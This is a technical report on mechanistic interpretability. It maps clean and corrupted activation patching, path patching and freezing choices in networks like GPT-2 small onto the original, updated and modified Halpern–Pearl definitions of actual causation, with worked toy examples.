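# Clean and corrupted activation patching as tests of Halpern–Pearl actual causation

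## Background: two runs of a network and the question of what caused an output

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network cause a given output. The experimenter runs the network on two slightly different inputs, copies internal values from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand.

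The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the first of the Halpern–Pearl definitions in 2001, to say when one event actually caused another. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) distinguishes claims of actual causation, which concern particular events, from general causal claims. For example, it is a general claim that smoking causes lung cancer, and a claim of actual causation that David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer last year.

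Patching looks like a natural test of actual causation, since both concern a particular event, in this case a network's answer to a given prompt. Yet few published works connect the two. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, examines patching using counterfactual theories of causation in general. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, compute Halpern–Pearl causes of a network's predictions, but their candidate causes are input features, such as a loan applicant's income, which lie outside the network. Neither work matches each kind of patched run to the clause of the definitions that it tests. That has to be worked out from the definitions themselves, which first requires describing a network in their terms.

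### The network as a causal model

A causal model, in Halpern's sense, consists of variables and equations. Exogenous variables take their values from outside the model, and every other variable has an equation that gives its value as a function of the rest. A setting of the exogenous variables is called a context. If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, the context determines the value of every variable, because the equations can be solved in order, each using values already computed. An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

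A trained language model fits this scheme with very little adjustment. One example is GPT-2 small, the network that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every candidate for the next token a score, called a logit. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and an MLP, which transforms the information at each position. The heads and MLPs all read from and add to a running sum, called the residual stream. If the stream enters attention layer i with the value xᵢ, and each head j adds hᵢⱼ(xᵢ), it leaves with the value xᵢ + Σⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ).

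A network can be described as a causal model in which the tokens set the context and the variables are the network's components (heads, MLPs, or whatever other parts the experimenter treats as units). Each variable's value in a given run is that component's activation, and the trained weights supply the equations. A forward pass, one run from tokens to logits, solves those equations in order, without loops, because each layer takes input only from earlier ones. Overwriting an activation during a forward pass is an intervention in Halpern's sense.

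Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) formalize this picture in *Causal Abstraction*, except that they treat the input neurons as ordinary variables and feed in a prompt by overwriting them. When the tokens are exogenous variables, as they are here, a new prompt means a new context, while a patch is an intervention within a context. This distinction matters for the rest of the report because the definitions of actual causation always apply to one model in one context.

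The equations of a neural network are known, whereas someone who models a forest fire has to guess at them. Mueller calls networks complete causal graphs because the computation fully accounts for how an input becomes an output. Experimenters still have to choose the variables. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that they patch whole layers, attention heads or single neurons. A verdict of actual causation holds only relative to the variables chosen, so a layer may pass a test that each of its heads fails.

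### Noising and denoising

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the demonstration prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which the network should continue with "Mary". A run on this prompt is the clean run, which shows the behaviour to be explained. One of the corrupted prompts they list changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the correct continuation. A run on that prompt is the corrupted run.

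The choice of partner prompt determines which components patching can find. This one swaps the roles of the two people and leaves the opening sentence unchanged, so patching will pick out components that track who receives the milk. It will miss components that only register that a name should come next, because their values have no reason to differ between the runs. The prompts first differ at the eighth word, and GPT-2 reads from left to right, so every component has the same value in both runs at the first seven words, and copying it there would change nothing. The prompts must also line up token by token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which uses patching, excludes pairs whose clean and corrupted versions differ in length.

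The usual measurement is the logit difference L, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of this type and found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name, which the network preferred 99.3% of the time. The corrupted prompt is also an ordinary sentence of this type, with the names' roles reversed, so L should be about as far below zero on it as it is above zero on the clean prompt.

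Noising copies corrupted values into the clean run. For a component X it goes as follows.

1. Run the network on the corrupted prompt and store the value of X.
2. Start a run on the clean prompt. This is the base run, the one that receives the patch.
3. When the forward pass reaches X, discard the value that X would have taken and write in the stored corrupted value.
4. Let all later components compute as usual from what they now receive.
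5. Read off L and compare it with L in the unpatched clean run.

The experimenter is looking for patches that break the behaviour. For example, Wang and colleagues tested a set of heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. They took these heads' outputs from sentences with the subject and recipient swapped, as in the corrupted prompt above, wrote them into clean runs, and recomputed the rest. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so on average the wrong name's logit now exceeded the right name's by almost as much as it had trailed before.

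Denoising swaps the roles of the two runs. The experimenter stores the value of X from the clean run, then substitutes it for X in the corrupted run and lets the later components recompute. L starts out negative, and the patches of interest are those that restore the preference for "Mary". In the clean context c, X has the value X(c), and in the corrupted context k, it has the value X(k). Noising is the intervention X ← X(k) in context c, and denoising is X ← X(c) in context k.

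Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these are different experiments and can give quite different results. Apart from X, the first patched run is clean and the second is corrupted, so the two have few values in common. Researchers often use only one direction. For example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tested clean values in corrupted runs and left the comparison with the reverse to later work.

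### Frozen and recomputed components

Step 4 of the procedure involves a choice about how the components other than X get their values in the patched run. Each can be recomputed from its own equation, so that it responds to the patch, or frozen at a stored value regardless of its inputs. Standard patching recomputes all of these components.

For many components, it makes no difference whether we freeze or recompute them. A head that comes before X, or beside it in the same layer, receives nothing from X, so in a clean base run it takes its clean value either way. The two choices differ only downstream of X, where freezing a component blocks the routes that pass through it. Wang and colleagues use this in path patching, a variant that isolates a single connection. To find what a head sends directly to some later component, the target, they run the network on the original prompt, patch the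 head with its value from the other prompt, freeze all the other heads at their original values, and let the MLPs recompute. The patch can then reach the target only by routes that pass through no other head. They store the target's resulting value, then do a final run in which they overwrite only the target with that value and let everything after it recompute.

Wang and colleagues use "freezing" only for holding a component at the value it had in the base run before any patch. But an experimenter has stored values from both runs, so when the base run is clean, they could also hold a later head at its corrupted value. In the forward pass, this is another patch, because overwriting is the same operation whichever run the value comes from. The experimenter decides whether to count it as part of the candidate cause or as part of the background, and this choice doesn't change the network's output.

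A whole run can also be described in more than one way. Geiger and colleagues define the direct effect of a change of input, around a component, by switching to the new input while the component keeps its old value. If the input changes from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, the resulting run has corrupted tokens and a clean value for X, exactly as in denoising. The only difference is the baseline, which is the corrupted run for denoising and the clean run for the direct effect. Interpreting a patched run therefore requires specifying which input is the actual context, the one that counts as what really happened. Here it is the clean input unless otherwise stated, so a component's clean value is its actual value and any other value is non-actual.

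Strobel and colleagues sort their input features similarly when they search for causes. They change each feature as part of the candidate cause, hold it at its actual value, or let it follow its equation. They do not hold background features at non-actual values, because the version of the definitions they adopt does not permit it.

### From a logit difference to an event

The definitions apply to events, which either occur or don't, but a logit difference L is a number. We can define an event from it by choosing a threshold τ and letting the outcome event φ be the statement that L > τ. Strobel and colleagues do this with a network that scores loan applicants for risk. The outcome is "high risk" if the score is at least 0.5, and their example applicant scores 0.66. In their view, which outputs count as the outcome is a modelling choice, separate from the rest of their method.

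For the two prompts about the milk, φ has to hold in the clean run and fail in the corrupted one, so τ must lie between the two values of L. Zero is the obvious choice, since φ then means that the network gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John", but the choice of τ can change the verdict on a component. The heads that Wang and colleagues patched carry two signals, one about which name is repeated and one about where it appeared. Reversing only the name signal left the mean logit difference at 1.77, and reversing only the position signal took it to −0.99. If these averages were the results of single runs, φ would fail only under the position change with τ = 0, but under either change with τ = 2.

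Heimersheim and Nanda advise against yes-or-no measures in exploratory work because, when many components each contribute a little, a threshold can hide real contributions or give all the credit to the component that happens to push the output past it. They prefer the logit difference, though it has a weakness in denoising. A patch that simply damages the network brings the two logits closer together, which raises L from its negative starting point. A threshold at zero gives some protection, because this effect alone raises L only to about zero. Mueller points out that researchers who measure continuous effects also commonly apply a threshold, keeping only the components whose effect exceeds some cut-off, which again produces a yes-or-no list of causes.

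Average effects raise a separate difficulty, because an actual cause is a cause on one occasion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rank questions about what would have happened on a single prompt above questions about average effects, and hold that claims about single prompts largely go unverified. This is less of a problem for an overwritten activation. The network is deterministic, so running the same prompt again with the new value shows what would have happened, though the result gives no assurance about other prompts.

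### The but-for test

The oldest test of actual causation, still used in law, asks whether the outcome would have occurred but for the supposed cause. In a causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of φ in a context if X = x and φ both hold there and φ fails under X ← x′ for some other value x′, with everything else free to respond. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which applies patching to instructions that backfire, uses essentially this reasoning to infer that a component is causally involved if replacing its activation changes the behaviour. Noising with everything recomputed is a but-for test that tries one alternative value, X(k).

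The test fails under preemption, where one event produces the outcome and so stops a backup that would otherwise have produced it. For example, Suzy's rock shatters a bottle an instant before Billy's would have. The test also fails under overdetermination, where two events occur and each alone would have been enough. Removing either event leaves the other in place, so neither passes the test.

Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small for the task with the milk and the two names, so this failure occurs in practice. Halpern and Pearl address it by changing the candidate cause while holding certain other variables fixed. One can ask what would have happened if Suzy had not thrown and Billy's rock had still missed, as it actually did, or if neither had thrown, although Billy actually did. An experimenter who noises one head and wants to keep a later head from compensating can likewise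 freeze the later head at its clean value or at its corrupted one, and either takes a single line of code. What does the choice of frozen value commit the experimenter to?

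## The three Halpern–Pearl definitions and the values they allow

Every version of the Halpern–Pearl definition allows the later head to be frozen at its clean value. Only the two older versions allow it to be frozen at its corrupted value, and only if some further runs give the required results.

Halpern and Pearl published the original definition in 2001 in a conference paper, *Causes and Explanations*. Hopkins and Pearl then found a case in which it gives the wrong verdict, and Halpern and Pearl replaced it with the updated definition in the paper's 2005 journal version. Halpern proposed the modified definition in 2015. Each definition has three conditions, AC1, AC2 and AC3. The definitions differ only in AC2.

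### What every version requires

A candidate cause can be one event or several together, so X now stands for one or more variables and x for their values. As before, c is the actual context and X(c) is the value of X in c. The formula [Y ← y]φ means that φ holds in c after the intervention Y ← y is made and everything else is recomputed. The formula ¬φ means that φ fails.

**AC1.** X = x and φ both hold in context c.

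This condition rules out events that didn't happen as causes. If the clean run is the actual run, only clean activations can be causes of the clean behaviour.

**AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause, but AC3 excludes the sneeze. Similarly, if patching a group of heads breaks a behaviour, the group is not necessarily a cause, because patching a smaller group might have broken it too.

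Under the original definition, a cause is always a single event. Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved this, as did Hopkins independently. A group of heads can therefore never be a cause in the original sense, although each head in the group may be one. The updated and modified definitions allow causes that consist of several events.

### The four clauses of AC2

The original and updated definitions both begin with a necessity clause, which divides all the variables that have equations into two groups, Z and W, with X in Z.

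**AC2(a).** For some such division, some alternative value x′ of X and some setting w of W,

[X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ.

In words, φ fails when X changes while W is held at w. This is the but-for test with a background that the experimenter may alter. Halpern and Pearl describe Z as the active causal process from X to φ. They prove that Z never needs to include a variable that lies off every path from X to φ, so W can contain all such variables. Under this clause, w can be any setting of the variables in W.

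The original definition adds a sufficiency clause, which uses the same W and w.

**AC2(b).** For every subset Z′ of Z,

[X ← X(c), W ← w, Z′ ← Z′(c)]φ.

This clause requires φ to hold when X is returned to its actual value and W stays at w, no matter which variables in Z are also frozen at their actual values. The updated definition replaces it with a stricter clause.

**AC2(b^u).** For every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z,

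[X ← X(c), W′ ← w, Z′ ← Z′(c)]φ.

The variables in W′ take their values from w, and the rest of W is recomputed unless something else holds it fixed. So φ must hold when all of W is set to its values in w, and also when any part of W is.

The modified definition has only one clause.

**AC2(a^m).** For some set W of variables outside X and some alternative value x′ of X,

[X ← x′, W ← W(c)]¬φ.

This is AC2(a) with w restricted to the actual values of W. Everything outside X and W recomputes.

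Halpern calls the triple (W, w, x′) a witness. In a patching experiment, it specifies which components to freeze, the values to freeze them at, and the value to write into the candidate. AC2 requires only one witness, so a failed experiment rules out only the triple that was tested.

### Why an altered background needs a sufficiency check

AC2(a) by itself would make almost anything a cause. Suppose lightning starts a forest fire while a bystander sneezes. Let L = 1 if lightning strikes, S = 1 if the bystander sneezes and FF = 1 if the forest burns, with the equation FF = L. We can try to use AC2(a) to show that the sneeze caused the fire.

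1. Both S = 1 and FF = 1 hold, so AC1 is satisfied.
2. Put L in W and choose w = 0, so that there is no lightning.
3. Change S from 1 to 0. The forest does not burn, so AC2(a) is satisfied.
4. The candidate is a single event, so AC3 has nothing to remove.

Step 2 removes the lightning, which prevents the fire whatever the bystander does. AC2(b) requires the forest to burn when S is set back to 1 and L stays at 0, and it doesn't burn. An experimenter could get the same misleading result in a network by noising an irrelevant head and also adding a patch near the output that by itself makes the network prefer "John". The behaviour breaks, but restoring the head with the patch still in place does not bring it back.

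Restoring X alone is enough to rule out the sneeze as a cause. The further checks on subsets of Z handle preemption. They stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause when Suzy's rock has already shattered the bottle. Halpern and Pearl reject the seemingly simpler rule that every variable in Z must keep its actual value when W changes. In their counterexample, two people vote for a measure that needs only one vote to pass, and a machine records the total, M = 2. To show that the first vote is a cause, we set the second to 0, so that the measure passes only if the first voter is in favour. But M is then 1 when the first voter is in favour, so a rule that M must stay at 2 would prevent either vote from counting as a cause.

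The journal version defends the weaker requirement on the ground that a change in one variable can always produce some slight change in another. In a language model, every head adds to the residual stream, so holding one head at a non-actual value will usually shift many later activations slightly. AC2(b) allows these shifts as long as φ still holds.

The updated definition added the checks on subsets of W after Hopkins and Pearl pointed out that the original definition counts loading a gun as a cause of death even when nobody fires that gun.

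The modified definition needs none of these checks because it requires w to be the actual setting W(c). Every intervention in AC2(b) and AC2(b^u) then sets a variable to the value it already had, which corresponds to copying clean activations into the clean run. Any recomputed variable also keeps its actual value, since its inputs are unchanged. The resulting run is therefore identical to the actual one, in which φ holds by AC1.

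Halpern and Pearl noticed in 2001 that holding the variables in W at their actual values satisfies AC2(b) automatically. They allowed other values anyway because they thought that some genuine causes show up only when W takes those values. In Pearl's earlier work, an event was, roughly, an actual cause if the effect depended on it with W at its actual values, and a contributory cause if the effect depended on it only with W at other values. The original and updated definitions dropped this distinction, and Halpern notes that the modified definition partly restores it.

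### But-for causes and parts of causes

Halpern states in Proposition 2.2 that if a single event X = x is a but-for cause of φ, it is a cause of φ under all three definitions.

The proof takes W to be empty, so no variables are frozen in the witness. Since X = x is a but-for cause, AC1 holds and there is some x′ for which [X ← x′]¬φ. With W empty, AC2(a) and AC2(a^m) both reduce to this formula, so both hold. AC2(b) holds because setting X and any subset of the other variables to their actual values leaves the actual run unchanged, so φ still holds. AC2(b^u) adds no further requirement, because the only subset of the empty set is itself. AC3 holds because X is a single variable. The definitions can therefore give different verdicts on a single event only when it fails the but-for test.

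AC2 requires some alternative value x′ but doesn't specify which. The journal version also describes contrastive claims, in which the alternative is part of the claim. On one reading, X = x rather than X = x′ caused φ if X = x is a cause of φ and φ fails under X ← x′. The outcome can have a contrast too, if AC2(a) is changed to require a particular rival outcome instead of only requiring that φ fail. Both additions suit patching, because the corrupted run supplies the alternative value and the rival outcome. For example, one might conclude that a head having its clean value rather than its corrupted one caused the network to prefer "Mary" rather than "John".

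When a cause under the modified definition consists of several events, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause. His Theorem 2.3 states that if X = x is part of a cause of φ under the modified definition, it is a cause of φ under both older definitions, the original and the updated.

To illustrate the proof, suppose two heads, A and B, together form a cause under the modified definition. Changing both breaks the behaviour, perhaps with some other components frozen at their clean values. By AC3, changing either one alone does not break it, whichever other components we freeze at their clean values.

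To show that A alone is a cause under the original definition, we move B from the candidate cause to the background W, at its changed value. The run in which both heads change is the same as before, so AC2(a) holds. If AC2(b) failed, there would be a run in which A has its clean value, B has its changed value, any other frozen components have their clean values, and φ fails. That run would make B a cause by itself under the modified definition, which contradicts AC3 for the pair, so AC2(b) holds.

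AC2(b^u) adds runs in which B or some of the other frozen components recompute. If B keeps its changed value, the same contradiction rules out a failure. If B recomputes, every overwritten component is set to its clean value, so the run is identical to the clean run.

The theorem gives two ways to report an experiment in which both heads are set to their corrupted values and the behaviour breaks. Under the modified definition, the second head belongs to the candidate cause, and the experimenter must show that neither head would pass alone. Under the older definitions, the second head can belong to the background, and the experimenter must run the sufficiency checks.

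### The forest fire

The standard example of the difference is a forest fire. Lightning strikes (L = 1), an arsonist drops a lit match (MD = 1), and the forest burns (FF = 1). The fire requires both events in the conjunctive form (FF = L ∧ MD), while either one is enough in the disjunctive form (FF = L ∨ MD).

| L | MD | FF if both are needed (AND) | FF if either is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|
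| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three definitions agree on the AND form. The fire needs both the lightning and the match, so each is a but-for cause, and by Proposition 2.2 each is a cause under all three definitions. The pair is not a cause, because AC3 excludes a conjunction when one of its parts already satisfies AC1 and AC2.

In the OR form, neither event passes the but-for test. To test the lightning under the original definition, we put L and FF in Z and MD in W, and set MD to 0. With L = 0 the forest does not burn, so AC2(a) holds. With L = 1 it burns even without the match, so AC2(b) holds. The updated definition also requires the forest to burn when L = 1 and MD keeps its actual value of 1, which it does. The lightning is therefore a cause under both definitions, and the same argument works for the match. *Graded Causation and Defaults*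 (2013) traces this result to AC2(a).

The modified definition does not let us set MD to 0 as background, because its actual value is 1. If we remove the lightning, the match burns the forest whether we freeze MD at 1 or leave it alone. The lightning is therefore not a cause by itself, and by symmetry neither is the match. Because removing both prevents the fire and neither event is a cause by itself, the pair L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 is a cause and each event is part of it.

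Halpern shows that this verdict depends on which variables the model contains. Suppose we add three variables for whether the fire came about by lightning only, by the match only, or by both. The forest burns if any of these equals 1. In the actual context, "both" is 1 and the other two are 0. If we freeze "lightning only" and "match only" at 0 and remove the lightning, "both" becomes 0 and there is no fire. Under the modified definition, the lightning and the match are therefore now each a cause on its own.

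If we instead add only the variable for "match only", with an equation that makes the forest burn if lightning strikes or this variable is 1, the lightning is a cause under all three definitions and the match is not even part of one. Halpern defends these shifts by arguing that including a variable for the mechanism shows that we care about the mechanism. Likewise, treating a later component of a network as a separate variable can change whether a head counts as a cause.

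### The case for the change and the case against

Halpern made the change mainly because people who argue about causes appeal to what actually happened. For example, we say that Suzy broke the bottle because her rock hit it and Billy's did not. The modified definition reflects this by allowing only actual values in the background. It is also shorter and makes it computationally easier to decide whether something is a cause.

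The original and updated definitions also give some verdicts that are hard to accept. In an example from Livengood that Halpern discusses, candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and only A's voters are causes of the victory under these two definitions. But if there is a third candidate, C, who receives no votes, each of B's voters becomes a cause too. This is because the definitions let us suppose that eight of A's voters had chosen C, which leaves A with nine votes and C with eight. A then wins if a given B voter stays with B, but ties with C if that voter switches to C. Under the modified definition, B's voters are not causes, because A's voters must keep their actual votes when they are part of the background.

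Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, supports the modified definition for a different reason. On a widely shared view, a cause is a necessary element of a set of events that is sufficient for the outcome. Beckers doubts that AC2(b) expresses this kind of sufficiency, because the setting W = w need not have occurred, so X = x and W = w need not form a set of actual events. Beckers gives twelve definitions based on this view and proves that one of them is equivalent to the modified definition, but finally recommends a different one.

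If two arsonists each drop a match and either match would have burned down the forest, most people would agree with the older definitions that each is a cause of the fire. Halpern concedes that this arguably favours the older definitions, but he credits the modified definition with distinguishing the AND fire from the OR fire. Halpern and Pearl, however, drew that distinction differently, by separating causes from explanations. On their account, one lit match is a reasonable explanation of the OR fire, but in the AND fire it leaves an investigator asking what else was needed.

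According to Beckers, Halpern later suggested treating every part of a cause as a cause. Both arsonists would then be causes of the fire, but a bodyguard who puts an antidote in coffee that nobody has poisoned would also be a cause of the victim's survival. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, and both conditions hold. This case has the same form as the OR fire, yet most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. No definition that uses only equations and values can accept the arsonists and reject the bodyguard. To separate such cases, Halpern adds a ranking of how normal different situations are and sets aside witnesses that are less normal than what actually happened. A network's weights supply its equations but not such a ranking.

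Treating parts of causes as causes would also leave some disagreements, because the converse of Theorem 2.3 is false. Halpern gives the example of two companies that pollute a river. Company A dumps 100 kilograms, company B dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the modified definition, only A is a cause, and B is not even part of one, since A's pollution would have killed the fish without B's. Under the older definitions, whether B is a cause depends on what A could have dumped. If A's only options were 0 and 100 kilograms, B is not a cause. If A could have dumped 50, B is a cause, because with A at 50 the fish die if B pollutes and live if it does not.

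Activations vary continuously, so a background head can be held at a value halfway between its clean and corrupted ones, just as company A might have dumped 50 kilograms. Under the original and updated definitions, allowing these intermediate values can make another head a cause. The modified definition only allows the background head to be held at its clean value, so its other possible values make no difference.

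## Noising: corrupted values in a clean run

Suppose the clean run is what actually happened, and we noise one component X while everything else recomputes. Halpern would write the witness for this experiment as (∅, ∅, X(k)). The two empty sets mean that we freeze nothing, and X(k) is the alternative value we write into X, here the corrupted one. If φ fails in the patched run, the clean value X = X(c) is a but-for cause of φ, and by Proposition 2.2 it is a cause under all three definitions.

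AC1 has to hold on the prompt being tested. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on a few prompts even without a patch. On those prompts φ is false in the clean run, so it has no causes to find by noising.

Published measurements of noising usually differ slightly from a but-for test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, measure the output with the component's corrupted value written into the clean run, then subtract the same measure for the unpatched clean run. They average this difference over prompt pairs and rank components by its absolute size. A component can therefore rank high because noising it strengthens the behaviour, in which case φ still holds. A component can also rank low even though it is a but-for cause on one prompt. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that matter for only one clean prompt, for instance because they respond to a particular name, and the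 average gives these little weight.

### Freezing can hide a dependence or reveal one

A toy network has two components, A and M. A is 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and M copies A. The logit difference is L = 2A + 1.5M − 1, and φ is the event L > 0. A affects L both directly and through M.

| Run | A | M | L | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | holds |
| A noised, M recomputed | 0 | 0 | −1 | fails |
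| A noised, M frozen at its clean value | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | holds |
| M noised | 1 | 0 | 1 | holds |

Noising A with M recomputed lowers L from 2.5 to −1, so A = 1 is a but-for cause of φ. If we freeze M at its clean value, M still adds 1.5 and L falls only to 0.5. This second result does not count against A, because AC2(a^m) requires only that φ fails with some set of variables frozen, and here it fails with the empty set. An experimenter who ran only the frozen version would wrongly conclude that the behaviour does not depend on A.

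Suppose the formula for L stays the same, but M is now 1 only if the prompt is clean and A is 0, so M acts as a backup for A. M is then 0 in both unpatched runs, and L is 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted one. Noising A changes M to 1, which gives L = 0.5, so φ still holds. Noising A with M frozen at its clean value of 0 gives L = −1, so φ fails. This time, freezing M reveals a dependence that noising A alone missed. The backup heads in GPT-2 small can hide a dependence in much the same way.

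The run that reveals it satisfies AC2(a^m) with W = {M}, w = 0 and x′ = 0. The sufficiency clauses of the older definitions hold automatically whenever the variables we hold fixed keep their actual values, as M does here. A positive result from noising a single component therefore establishes a cause under all three definitions, whether we recompute the other components or freeze some of them at their clean values.

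In both versions of the toy network, freezing M isolates A's direct contribution to L, so M is an off-path component for that test. To test the route through M, we would have to let M respond to A.

Measurements on a real model show that freezing later components can either exaggerate a neuron's importance or hide it. Kramár and colleagues noised neurons in the language model Pythia-12B on a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, with Beijing in the corrupted version. For each neuron, they compared the direct effect, which bypasses all later components, with the total effect. Two neurons that a fast approximation to patching had badly underestimated had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, so later components were cancelling most of what these neurons did. Freezing those components would make the two neurons look far more important. Across every neuron at every token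 position, however, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0, because a neuron at any position before the last has no direct connection to the output. Freezing everything downstream would hide the influence of all neurons at those earlier positions.

### Path patching in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about the milk. Their corrupted prompts keep the sentence structure but replace the names with three unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob went to the store. Charlie gave a bottle of milk to". They stored the activations from both prompts, then did the two patched runs described earlier on the clean prompt. In the frozen run, a head h takes its corrupted value and every other head is held at its clean value, while the MLPs and layer norms (rescaling steps) recompute. The final run overwrites only the target,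 using its value from the frozen run, and yields L.

Wang and colleagues averaged L over more than 200 prompt pairs and compared this average with that of the unpatched network. Their first target was the final state of the residual stream, from which the network computes the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the number before the point is the layer) greatly reduced L. These heads attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output, so Wang and colleagues call them name mover heads. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased L.

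This experiment fits the modified definition closely, although Wang and colleagues do not discuss actual causation. The only step after the final state turns it into logits, so the final run gives the same L as the frozen run. The frozen run is the intervention X ← X(k), W ← W(c), where X is the head h and W contains all the other heads. If L drops below the threshold on a given prompt, h is a cause of φ on that prompt under all three definitions. We cannot tell from a drop in the average alone on which prompts this happens. On a prompt where patching head 10.7 or 11.10 raises L, that head cannot pass this test, however large the effect, because φ still holds.

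Neither "Mary" nor "John" appears in these corrupted prompts, so little in them favours either name, and L should be near zero in the corrupted run. With a threshold of τ = 0, φ may therefore hold in both runs. A threshold partway between zero and the clean value of L would separate the runs better.

Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute because they count a route through MLPs as direct and want to exclude only routes through other heads. Freezing the MLPs as well would test a different witness, which the modified definition also allows. Geiger and colleagues mention that simpler path-patching experiments freeze nothing.

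The translation changes when the target lies inside the network. Wang and colleagues asked which heads influence the queries of the name mover heads, the vectors that determine where those heads attend. They found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. In the final run of this experiment, h has its clean value and only the queries have changed, taking their values from the frozen run. The final run is therefore a but-for test of the queries. The frozen run tests, under AC2(a^m), whether h caused the queries to have their clean values. Positive results in both runs do not establish that h caused φ, because h also affects the output by other routes, and those effects may cancel its effect through the queries.

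### Giving each path its own variable

A causal model whose variables are heads has no variable for the connection between two heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, supply one by rewriting the network. In their example, a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. If every occurrence gets its own copy, the formula becomes

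f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

When all four copies are equal, the output is the same as before. Setting only x₃ to the corrupted input tests the path through both layers and leaves the other three paths clean. If we treat the copies as variables, patching a path is an ordinary intervention again, and the definitions of actual causation apply to it, but in a different causal model. A verdict about x₃ is therefore about a path, not the component f₀.

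Wang and colleagues corrupt one path and look for a change in the output, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupt every path that is unimportant according to a hypothesis and check that the output stays the same. They tried this on induction in a transformer with two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. In induction, a network that has seen "Nathan" earlier in a text completes a later "N" with "athan". Two heads in the second layer, called induction heads, carry this out.

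They scored each hypothesis on a scale where 100% means the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction) does not change on any example, and 0% means the hypothesis does no better than treating all paths through the induction heads as unimportant. Their first hypothesis, which kept a short list of paths clean, scored 28.2%. Adding paths through more first-layer heads, which the simple explanation leaves out, raised the score to 48.6%, so those paths mattered a good deal.

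### Natural direct effects

Freezing later components at their clean values is similar to measuring a natural direct effect in statistics. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the natural direct effect of changing X as the change in the outcome when every intermediate variable keeps the value it had before X changed. In a discrimination case, for example, the question is whether the employer would have decided differently if the applicant's gender had been different but their qualifications had been the same.

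For a patched network, with W as the frozen later components, the natural direct effect of noising X is

L(X ← X(k), W ← W(c)) − L(clean).

In the first toy network, the natural direct effect of noising A is 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, and the total effect is −1 − 2.5 = −3.5. The remaining −1.5 passes through M. The direct effect is more than half of the total, but it does not make φ fail. Any nonzero change in L counts as a natural direct effect, while AC2(a^m) requires L to cross the threshold.

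If W contains all the other heads but the MLPs recompute, the effect is direct only with respect to heads. Pearl also defines path-specific effects, which pass along a chosen set of paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe their version of path patching as a deterministic form of these. They also describe noising a single component as the natural indirect effect that switching prompts has through that component. The run is the same as in the but-for test, but the prompt is now the cause and the component is an intermediate variable.

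Pearl contrasts the natural direct effect with the controlled direct effect, in which the experimenter sets the intermediate variables to any chosen values. In his example, a drug works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient takes aspirin only when treated with the drug. If we give the drug but keep the aspirin at zero, its untreated level, the patient does not recover, so the drug has no natural direct effect. It does have a controlled direct effect, because if we set the aspirin to some positive dose, the patient recovers with the drug and not without it.

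In medicine, the natural direct effect is hard to measure because it requires knowing how much aspirin the same patient would have taken without treatment. Pearl points out that one can rarely test the same person under both conditions. We can test a network under both conditions with just one more forward pass on the same prompt.

### Corrupted values in the background

Suppose we noise X and also hold some off-path components W at their corrupted values. If φ fails, the run satisfies AC2(a), with a witness that uses non-actual values. We can't conclude from this alone that X contributed, because the changes in W might have broken the behaviour on their own, just as removing the lightning prevented the fire whether or not the bystander sneezed.

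The controlled direct effect shows what has gone wrong in such a case. It compares two runs that have the same background:

L(X ← X(k), W ← W(k)) − L(X ← X(c), W ← W(k)).

Subtracting L in the unpatched clean run instead would attribute W's effect to X. AC2(b) first requires φ to hold in the run on the right of the minus sign, where X is clean and W is corrupted. The original definition then requires φ to still hold when we also freeze any of the remaining components at their clean values. A test in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues is a run of this general kind, since it corrupts everything outside a chosen set of paths and checks that the behaviour survives.

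In the toy network where M copies A, holding A at its corrupted value of 0 lets M = 1 qualify as a cause of φ under the original and updated definitions. With M also at 0, L is −1 and φ fails, which satisfies AC2(a). With M back at 1 and A still at 0, L is 0.5 and φ holds, which satisfies the original AC2(b). The updated definition also requires φ to hold when A recomputes, and it does, because L returns to 2.5.

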